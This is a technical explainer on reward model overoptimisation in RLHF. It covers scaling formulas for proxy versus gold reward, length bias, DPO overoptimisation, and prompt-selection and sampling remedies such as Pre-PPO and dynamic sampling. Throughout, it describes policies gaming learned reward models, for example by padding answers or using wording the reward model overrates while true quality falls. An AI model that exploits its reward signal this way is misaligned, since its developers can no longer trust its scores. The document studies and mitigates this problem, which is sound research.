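$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

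The constants a and b are positive and differ between methods and reward models. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The starting policy has a score of 0. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They did not test the PPO formula this way, and it probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope approaches infinity.

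The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. For PPO the slope is a − b log d − b, which gives

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

The next table works this out for a = 1 and two values of b. The numbers are invented.

| KL divergence | Gold score, b = 0.40 | Gold score, b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
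| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 2.13 |
| 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 (peak) |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.94 |
| 148 | 0.01 | 1.53 |

Cutting b by an eighth doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the peak by a quarter. If the formula is right, small improvements in a reward model's robustness could therefore help a lot.

The formula also gives the share of the best possible gain that a policy keeps if training stops at the wrong time, and this share does not depend on a or b. Stopping too early loses less than stopping too late by the same factor. A policy at half the ideal KL divergence has 95% of the best possible gain, one at twice the ideal has 92%, and one at four times the ideal has only 61%. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so training for twice as long as ideal would bring it to about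 four times the ideal.

Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why the gold score falls behind the proxy score. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, part of every increase in the proxy score is noise. But if that noise is normally distributed, the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score did, so such noise can't explain why the gold score falls. They think it falls mostly because the policy starts to write responses unlike the proxy's training data.

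### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. In the PPO runs, a was nearly the same for every proxy, while b decreased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Extra passes over the same comparisons helped less than new ones. A proxy that always gives both responses an equal chance of being preferred has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

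Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n responses is then, on average, at most about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses, and in their model it gives no information about any others. Keeping the KL divergence below K sets another limit, and the lower one applies:

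$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. By this formula, the KL divergence a policy can usefully reach grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The returns from more data are also small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 40%, and a further tenfold increase would add less than 9%.

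The model omits an important fact, which is that real reward models learn about responses outside their training data. Its support comes mainly from experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and found that the peak gold score closely followed √(log M). For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the results rule out much faster growth but support this exact formula less firmly. The experiments used best-of-N and a method that reweights sampled responses, so nobody has yet shown that PPO follows the same rule.

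Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy.

Surprisingly, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues therefore set it to zero in all their other runs.

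Zheng and colleagues at Fudan, by contrast, found that the KL penalty was the most important part of their recipe. Both results can be right, because the Fudan group wanted long runs that did not collapse, and the penalty achieves this by keeping the policy away from the falling part of the curve. It can also steady the value model, though Gao and colleagues' runs evidently worked without this help. They warn that their result may depend on their hyperparameters, which were mostly defaults.

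PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimise. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike, and PPO's gold score peaked higher.

Their formula also gives an estimate of what fresh human comparisons are worth. Suppose a developer splits a run into k stages of equal length and trains a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

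$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

In the example with b = 0.40, four stages would raise the gain at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to 4.28. That is probably too optimistic, since Gao and colleagues did not test the assumptions and expect the formula to fail for very short stages. Still, the benefit of using several stages may explain why Meta collected Llama 2's preference data in 14 stages.

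### Longer answers as an easy way to score

A familiar error that PPO exploits is a reward model's bias towards long answers. If the longer answer in a preference pair is usually the better one, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length alone.

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" reports experiments with 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained on three kinds of preference data. WebGPT has answers to general questions with human labels, StackExchange uses upvotes as labels, and RLCD has dialogues with labels generated by a program. The paper groups responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compares rewards before and after PPO within each band. This excludes most of the reward gain that comes from longer responses.

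They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, so a response of 78 tokens would score 0.5. Language models judged each method's responses against the SFT model's.

| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT → PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
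| Share of reward gain not due to length (%) | 2.0 | 53.4 | 27.2 |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Win rate, longest of 8 SFT responses (%) | 48 | 57 | 52 |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers. On all three datasets, a reward formula based on length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences.

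The judges may have favoured long answers, but length can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, PPO with the length formula won more often than the longest of eight SFT responses, even though its answers averaged 118 tokens and theirs 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped, because it discourages repetition and other strange ways of filling space. Without the penalty, the length formula's win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD.

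The labels were much less biased towards length than the reward models were. People preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, but among several responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The reward model was most confident on pairs where length could be used to pick a winner, even when the longer answer was worse.

Singhal and colleagues tried many remedies, and none worked on all three datasets. Tripling the KL coefficient, from 0.04 to 0.12, cut the average WebGPT response to 120 tokens, but the judges preferred these responses to ordinary PPO's only 45% of the time. Another remedy removed training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked very well on StackExchange, where responses were shorter than the SFT model's and beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT it lowered the reward model's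 accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, so there was little left to learn from once length no longer predicted which answer won.

These were small models trained on noisy data from 2023, and some of the longer answers were probably more informative. Still, anyone who saw only the reward and the win rate would have thought PPO was learning what people value.

### DPO has the same problem

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether DPO is prone to overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. The study also covered the related methods IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with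 those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Many runs with a small β performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. Developers commonly train for one full pass, and if they test only the final model, they would miss the better, earlier one.

The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and overoptimised almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Larger policies seem to help here, whereas in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs they made no difference to overoptimisation. A likely reason for the difference is that DPO's policy is also its reward model, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the reward model.

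Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. We therefore can't tell from these data which describes DPO better.

The cause resembles the weakness that Xu and colleagues described in DPO's loss, where responses outside the dataset can gain probability without raising the loss. Contradictory labels can also cause this. Suppose one labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the reference model gives both the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy does too. The policy can do this by giving each a probability of 0.5, or by giving each a probability close to zero and nearly all the remaining probability to a response C that nobody compared. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved probability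 to sequences outside the data.

The weaker the model, the more closely its implied reward followed response length. Adding a length correction to the loss changed which β worked best but did not stop the overoptimisation.

Among DPO models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward during training had a clear relationship with the win rate. A DPO user therefore has to generate responses during training and have someone judge them, just as a PPO user does.

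### Larger policies, more responses and more prompts

Gao and colleagues used small proxies and one kind of score. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models from the GLM4 family, with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters.

Their reward models for chat learned from preference pairs, and those for mathematics and code learned to predict whether an answer was correct. The scores during PPO still came from a learned model, so the policy could exploit that model's mistakes, but the training signal for reasoning was better than in classic RLHF.

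With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the average score on three reasoning benchmarks by 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy but only 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. The gain also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the policy being larger than its reward model can't be the whole explanation.

Larger models also have fewer mistakes left to correct. The smallest SFT model averaged about 32% on these benchmarks, so if the gains are percentage points, PPO removed about 6.5% of its errors. The largest model's gain of 1.9 points would be the same share of its errors only if it had started at about 71%. That seems high for a 2024 model, because the benchmarks included difficult programming problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The benefit of PPO probably does shrink as models grow, but by less than the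 raw figures suggest.

The next table shows how a larger reward model and more responses per prompt affected the 9-billion-parameter policy. The scores are averages over five benchmarks: three on mathematics and science, one on code, and MMLU for factual knowledge. The SFT model scored 50.7.

| Reward model | Responses per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9 billion | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
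| 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Going from 4 responses per prompt to 16 added 0.7 points for PPO with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. Most of the benefit came from going from 1 to 4, roughly as expected if extra responses mainly reduce noise. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so going from 1 to 4 halves it, and going from 4 to 16 halves it again. Extra responses don't correct errors in the reward model. Hou and colleagues also increased the batch size in proportion, so using 16 responses meant generating four times as much text as using 4.

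The larger reward model with 4 responses beat the smaller one with 16, but the improvement was mostly in reasoning. With PPO and the larger reward model, MMLU fell from 71.4 to 70.4 with 4 responses and to 69.4 with 16. On AlignBench, a test of chat quality in Chinese, the smaller reward model produced better policies. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one fitted noise in the preference data. The Allen Institute team gave the same explanation for the poor results of its 70-billion-parameter reward model on code.

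PPO gained much less than best-of-N did from the same reward models. The reward models could pick out better responses than the PPO-trained policy produced, so at least some of the shortfall came from PPO itself.

To test longer training, the team collected more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose steadily throughout, but scores in mathematics and code improved quickly at first and then hardly moved. Someone who followed the reward would therefore have continued training after it stopped helping. This is a mild form of overoptimisation, in which true quality levels off without falling.

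More training data did improve the reward model. In a separate test on 11,000 mathematics questions, best-of-N accuracy kept rising as the team added questions. For the same number of labelled solutions, having more questions worked better than having more solutions to each. Gao and colleagues' experiment with repeated passes supports the same conclusion. A fixed labelling budget seems better spent on new prompts for the reward model than on more PPO.

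### Why InstructGPT used a small reward model

InstructGPT came in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. One reason was that their 175-billion-parameter reward models were unstable in training, and this instability would have carried over into the value model.

The other reason was the computing resources required. PPO trains two of its four networks, the policy and the value model, and trained parameters need more memory because the optimiser stores extra numbers for each of them. With a 175-billion-parameter policy and small reward and value models, the four networks have 362 billion parameters in total, of which 181 billion are trained. If all four networks had 175 billion parameters, the total would be 700 billion, with 350 billion trained.

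Gao and colleagues found that b kept falling as the proxies grew. That may not count against this choice, because their largest proxy had only 3 billion parameters and its labels contained no noise. People disagree about more than a quarter of pairs, which limits what a larger reward model can learn from their labels. Ivison and colleagues' gains from a 70-billion-parameter reward model were mostly in mathematics, which is fairly consistent with this limit.

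A developer today could separate the two networks, using a large reward model and a small value model, or use GRPO, which has no value model. Either choice would remove the instability that worried Ouyang and colleagues, but the developer would still need the compute to run a large reward model on every response.

### When a program checks the answers

Since 2024, developers have used far more computing power for reinforcement learning, mostly with automatic checks instead of a reward model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether the results of such training are predictable.

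They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, sampling 16 responses to each. A program checked the answers. The method resembled GRPO and had no KL penalty. On 1,000 problems kept out of training, the share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve in the amount of computing power C:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the compute at which training has achieved half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Doubling the compute from C_mid brings the gain to 67% of the maximum if B is 1, and to 80% if B is 2.

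The curve the team fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. No comparable forecast exists for PPO with a learned reward model on real benchmarks. Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score only because they had a gold model to measure it with.

Some settings changed the ceiling, while others changed only how fast training approached it. The largest effect in the table of choices came from using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This fix was needed because the programs that generated the responses and those that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, so PPO's ratio was wrong from the start. Huang and colleagues had turned off dropout in their summarisation runs for much the same reason.

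CISPO, the loss that Khatri and colleagues preferred, also raised the ceiling. PPO's clip removes a token from the gradient once its probability has moved too far, while CISPO keeps the token and caps the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

Three ways of normalising the advantages gave similar results, but all three subtracted the average reward for each prompt and differed only in what they divided by. The subtraction may be why normalisation helped PPO so much in the Tsinghua study, where it more than doubled the number of programming problems solved.

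Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that perform best in short runs can fall behind in long ones. This is a problem for anyone who tunes PPO on small experiments, including most of the researchers whose comparisons of PPO and DPO now guide practice.

With automatic checks, returns still diminish and the curve still flattens at A, but the flattening is visible in the reward. The reward is the share of correct answers, so when the policy stops improving on new problems of the same kind, the reward on them stops rising too. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the reward kept rising long after the benchmarks had levelled off.

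The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that, in this setting, a larger Llama 4 model, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This need not contradict Hou and colleagues, who measured how much each policy gained over its SFT model. The Llama comparison is of final scores, and a larger model can finish well ahead even if it gains less.

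## Which prompts to train on: ByteDance's experiment

Adding more prompts is one of the easiest ways to extend a PPO run, but it doesn't always help. When Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising after benchmark scores had levelled off. Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance tried millions of prompts in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

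ByteDance's researchers already had one million prompts from public sources and human annotators. They collected five million more, mainly open-source prompts for mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing, and ran PPO on the combined set. The resulting policy's score on their own tests peaked at 37.7 after about 3,500 steps and then declined. A policy of about 25 billion parameters trained on the original million prompts also scored 37.7.

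### Scores that looked too good

To find out why, the team examined the rewards. For some tasks, a program checks the response, for example by running code against tests. The other tasks use a *generative reward model*, a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. It compares the policy's response with a reference response and gives a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. On reasoning tasks, the reference is a correct answer. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model picks the best of several SFT responses as the reference.

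On about 90% of the new prompts, the score was above 0.5, meaning the reward model rated the policy's response above a strong reference. But when the team read the responses, many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The policy had learned wording patterns that the reward model overrated, and this problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

Their remedy, *Pre-PPO*, uses a first run to choose the prompts for a second:

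1. Run PPO on the original and new prompts together.
2. Score the responses to each new prompt with the generative reward model.
3. Normalise the scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing.
4. Keep the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which is about 500,000.
5. Add these to the original million and train again.

Normalising matters because typical scores differ between domains. Suppose, for illustration, that mathematics prompts average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and story prompts average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A mathematics prompt at 0.55 is half a standard deviation below its domain's average, while a story prompt at 0.75 is two standard deviations below. A single cut-off on the raw scores would select the mathematics prompt before the story prompt, and would select very few stories overall.

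### Code first, then mathematics

Shen and colleagues also changed the order of the training prompts. They began with coding alone, gradually added mathematics, and only later used the full mixture, because some rewards are harder to exploit than others. On tasks with automatic checks, test scores improved throughout the run. When the generative reward model had correct answers to compare with, scores improved until about step 2,800. When it had only SFT responses, scores improved until about step 2,100 and then fell. Starting with code and mathematics lets the policy make progress on those tasks before scores on the open-ended ones begin to fall.

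Other developers have made similar choices. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using automatic checkers for some tasks and, for others, a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon trained on mathematics and coding first and against a learned reward model last, so that the policy spends less time training on a reward it can exploit. They did not test the reverse order, so their model's good results don't show how much the order matters.

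### What the changes were worth

ByteDance's test set covers eight areas, including logical reasoning, science and mathematics (STEM), coding and general knowledge. A second version shares some prompts with the first but adds harder ones. The team tested a checkpoint every 100 steps on the first version, up to step 4,000, and picked the best for each method. This selection raises scores on the first version, so the second is the fairer test. The baseline is PPO on the original million prompts.

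| Policy size and test version | Baseline | Both changes | STEM gain | Coding gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion, first | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| 150 billion, first | 49.7 | 50.8 | +0.9 | +3.2 |
| 25 billion, second | 23.9 | 25.1 | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| 150 billion, second | 34.0 | 35.4 | +3.9 | +2.1 |

The gains are small but consistent. Human evaluators also rated the larger model higher (67.6 against 64.4, p = 0.01). Of the five skills they judged, only STEM showed a statistically significant gain. They noticed more problems with how the new model displayed code.

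The next table separates the two changes for the larger policy, on the second version of the tests.

| Training | STEM | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 28.0 | 48.5 | 34.0 |
| With Pre-PPO | 30.8 | 49.5 | 35.1 |
| With Pre-PPO, code and mathematics first | 31.9 | 50.7 | 35.4 |

Most of the overall gain came from choosing prompts. With the smaller policy, Pre-PPO made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that the baseline levelled off, while the Pre-PPO run continued to improve until step 4,000.

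The experiments lack an important comparison with a run that adds a random 10% of the new prompts, so we can't be sure whether the low scores mattered or only the smaller number of new prompts. Performance got worse when the team kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50%, but those sets were larger as well as less selective.

Shen and colleagues describe the selected prompts as both harder to learn from and harder to exploit. Two of their results suggest that the second property matters more. First, they chose the prompts with the smaller model and reused them for the larger one. If the aim is to match difficulty to the policy, this should work less well, but both policies were trained with the same reward model and could exploit the same weaknesses. Second, results improved slightly when the team restored the high-scoring mathematics and logic prompts that Pre-PPO had removed. On those tasks the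 reward model could compare responses with correct answers, so a high score was more likely to be accurate.

Shen and colleagues think the explanation is that learning coarse differences between responses early makes it harder to learn fine ones later. They sampled five responses to each prompt and measured the largest edit distance between any two, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Automatic checks gave clearly different scores even to nearly identical responses, as when one wrong digit spoils a solution. The generative reward model could do this when it had a correct answer, but otherwise its scores mostly reflected large differences. The team did not test its explanation by ordering prompts by edit distance, which it considers only a rough measure.

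### When every response earns the same reward

Some prompts are useless for a more general reason. A prompt gives GRPO no training signal when all the responses in its group earn the same reward. If GRPO samples eight answers to a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this happens when all eight are right or all eight are wrong.

| Right answers | Average reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
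|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

The average size of the advantages is largest, at 1, with four right and four wrong. With one or seven right, it is 0.66.

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G responses earn the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups *silent*. With eight responses per group, fewer than 1% of groups are silent at p = 0.5, but 43% are at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. As the policy improves, more of its training problems stop contributing.

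PPO compares each response with the value model's prediction instead. Suppose the policy solves a problem 90% of the time and the value model predicts 0.9. If all eight sampled answers are right, PPO gives each an advantage of about 0.1 (with λ = 1), whereas GRPO gives each zero. A rare success on a hard problem, where the prediction is 0.05, gets an advantage of 0.95 even if it is the only response sampled. An accurate value model therefore lets PPO learn from groups that give GRPO no signal. But PPO can't learn from a prompt either if every response the policy might write earns the same reward, because an accurate prediction then makes every advantage zero and an inaccurate one only adds noise.

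### Filtering by difficulty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses *dynamic sampling* to avoid training on problems that provide no training signal. The method samples 16 responses to each problem, discards problems whose responses are all right or all wrong, and draws more problems until it has a batch of 512. When the team trained Qwen2.5 32B on mathematics, this raised its AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, a larger gain than from any of the other four changes to GRPO. The team added dynamic sampling last, so the result doesn't show what it would do alone.

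Dynamic sampling discards many of the responses it generates. The DAPO team found that this hardly changed total training time, because each round has to wait for the longest responses anyway and the policy needed fewer updates. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that published step counts can understate the amount of sampling, because they include only updates, and there may be five times as many sampling rounds.

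The filter also tends to discard the hardest problems. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, eight responses all fail 66% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead samples more responses for such problems, and with 32 the chance that all of them fail falls to 19%.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that, on hard problems, discarding groups whose responses all receive the same reward increases the average size of the advantage more for wrong answers than for right ones. With a 10% success rate and eight responses per group, a wrong answer has a 48% chance of being in a group where the other seven also failed, which gives it an advantage of zero. Removing these groups nearly doubles the average size of the advantage for wrong answers but barely changes it for right ones. This may matter less than it seems, because the advantages in each remaining group still add up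 to zero, so the total push away from wrong answers equals the total push towards right ones.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about 75 steps. This is weak evidence against DAPO's version of the method, because the filter described in the paper can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and keep the others, while DAPO's filter keeps or discards all the responses to a prompt together.

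Work from 2026 mostly tries to find useful prompts with less computation. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that the policy solves about half the time and reports faster early gains. It also warns that tests on Qwen2.5-Math alone can mislead, because that model behaves unusually when the rewards are spurious. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) predicts how hard a prompt is, instead of generating responses to measure it. Such predictions can become outdated as the policy changes.

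Some developers also drop prompts that the policy usually, but not always, gets right. In the mathematics stage of *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues sampled responses to four times as many prompts as they needed, and kept groups of responses with an average reward above 0 and at most 0.8. The upper limit makes sense if the checker sometimes errs. Suppose it wrongly rejects one correct answer in 100. About 1% of its rejections are mistakes when the policy solves half the problems, but about half are when the policy solves 99%. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes how such small errors come to dominate what is left to learn, and the model's developers filtered their data again between stages.

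### What a low score can mean

Dynamic sampling removes problems at both extremes of the score range, while Pre-PPO keeps the lowest-scoring prompts in each domain. A prompt may score low because it is hard, because it is faulty, or because the reward model can't judge the responses.

A hard prompt is worth keeping if the policy sometimes answers it well, perhaps with more responses sampled for it. If the policy never succeeds, a developer can set the prompt aside and try it again later. *Rufus-Air* in effect did this during the mathematics stage, where problems returned to the training batches once the policy began to solve them.

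Developers should repair or remove faulty prompts, such as problems with wrong reference answers, because more training on them only does harm. To find them, Chang and colleagues gave the problems to a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and dropped those on which it earned no reward. This also removes sound problems that are too hard for the stronger model. The DAPO team reduced checking errors by rewriting problems to have whole-number answers. For example, one problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 now asks for the sum of the three numbers in that expression, which is 19.

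A prompt needs a different reward if the reward model can't judge the responses to it. In the last stage of *Rufus-Air*, for example, Chang and colleagues trained against an open reward model with 8 billion parameters and tried prompts from several preference datasets. With the varied and complex prompts of HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They concluded that the reward model could not score these responses reliably, and used simpler prompts from HH-RLHF instead. In that run, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts from Arena-Hard, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. They give no figures for the rejected runs, so it is hard to say how much the choice of prompts contributed.

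A rule that keeps prompts with low scores could easily have favoured the HelpSteer3 prompts. Shen and colleagues read high-scoring responses by hand but don't report doing the same for low-scoring ones, so the mix of hard, faulty and misjudged prompts in their selected 10% is unknown. Another reason for caution is that mathematics prompts did not help PPO in the Allen Institute's experiments when the reward model was weak.

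### Difficulty without an automatic check

The principle behind dynamic sampling should also hold for learned reward models, but the filter would need to change. A learned reward model rarely gives eight responses exactly the same score, so a filter that discards only prompts with identical scores would discard almost nothing. It would have to discard prompts with low reward variance instead, but high variance may only reflect the reward model's mistakes. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) discusses judges whose scores look accurate overall but are a poor guide to which response to a given prompt is best. It tested only the choice between responses and did not train a policy.

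One way round this is to turn the scores back into passes and failures. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains models to analyse data, samples eight responses per prompt and keeps prompts with a pass rate between 10% and 80%. On open-ended tasks, a response passes if a language model judge scores it above a threshold. This makes the filter usable, but the judge's errors near the threshold become false passes or failures.

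Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, tested a more direct approach on 4,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They trained Qwen3 1.7B with GRPO, using an 8-billion-parameter model to score its responses against a list of criteria written for each prompt. Before each pass through the data, the larger model also compared two of the smaller model's responses to each prompt. If it rated them equally good, it added a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the list. The table shows average scores on three tests of instruction following.

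| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1 |
| Original prompts | 50.5 |
| Harder prompts, whatever the policy could do | 50.2 |
| New requirements where responses were equally good | 52.0 |

Making prompts harder helped only when Kim and colleagues changed just the prompts on which the policy's responses no longer differed in quality. Adding requirements to every prompt or to random ones worked less well. This is the best evidence here that selecting prompts by difficulty can work without an automatic check. However, models score well on the tests by following many requirements at once, which the added requirements train them to do. The judge also used written criteria for every prompt, so the result may not hold for a Bradley–Terry reward model that gives only one overall score.

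## Mixing pretraining data into PPO: InstructGPT and later tests

Choosing better prompts can't protect every skill, because no set of training prompts covers everything a language model can do. To reduce InstructGPT's alignment tax, Ouyang and colleagues added pretraining text to the PPO updates and called the result PPO-ptx.

### What InstructGPT lost

The team compared its models with GPT-3, the pretrained model, on public benchmarks. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and the F1 score measures how much the wording of its answer overlaps with that of the correct one. BLEU, the translation score, measures overlap with a human translation. In HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, and in RTE it decides whether a statement follows from a passage. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples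 in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Plain PPO lowered the model's translation score by a third and its SQuADv2 score by 18 points, but raised its RTE score by almost 10 points. The SFT column only approximates PPO's starting point, because that SFT model was trained for 16 passes over the human-written answers, while the PPO runs started from a model trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in.

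Plain PPO lowered the largest model's scores the most on SQuADv2, DROP, HellaSwag and translation. On SQuADv2, it scored 10.8 points below GPT-3 at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 below at 6 billion and 17.8 below at 175 billion.

Some of the loss may come from a change in style. One DROP question asks which age group was the second largest, and the correct answer is "25 to 44". A model that puts those three words in a twelve-word sentence gets an F1 of about 0.4. Without worked examples showing the expected format, the SFT model scored 15.8 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 27.5. With examples, their scores were level, so the SFT model could evidently still do the task. Plain PPO stayed well below GPT-3 even with examples, so it had either lost some of the skill or become worse at copying the examples' format.

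### The extra term

PPO-ptx maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the usual PPO objective. In the second part, z is a piece of text from the pretraining data D, and the value rises when the policy gives that text a higher probability. Maximising this value is the same next-word training that produced GPT-3. Setting γ to zero gives plain PPO.

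For each minibatch, the program computes the PPO gradient, then the gradient on the pretraining text, multiplies the second by γ, and adds the two before updating the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every response, with γ = 27.8 and β = 0.02. They drew the examples at random from GPT-3's training data, using about two million over a run of 256,000 responses.

The value 27.8 has little meaning outside the InstructGPT setup. If another reward model gave the same rankings with scores twice as far apart, both β and γ would have to double to keep the same balance. A developer who copies the number may therefore get a much weaker or stronger effect.

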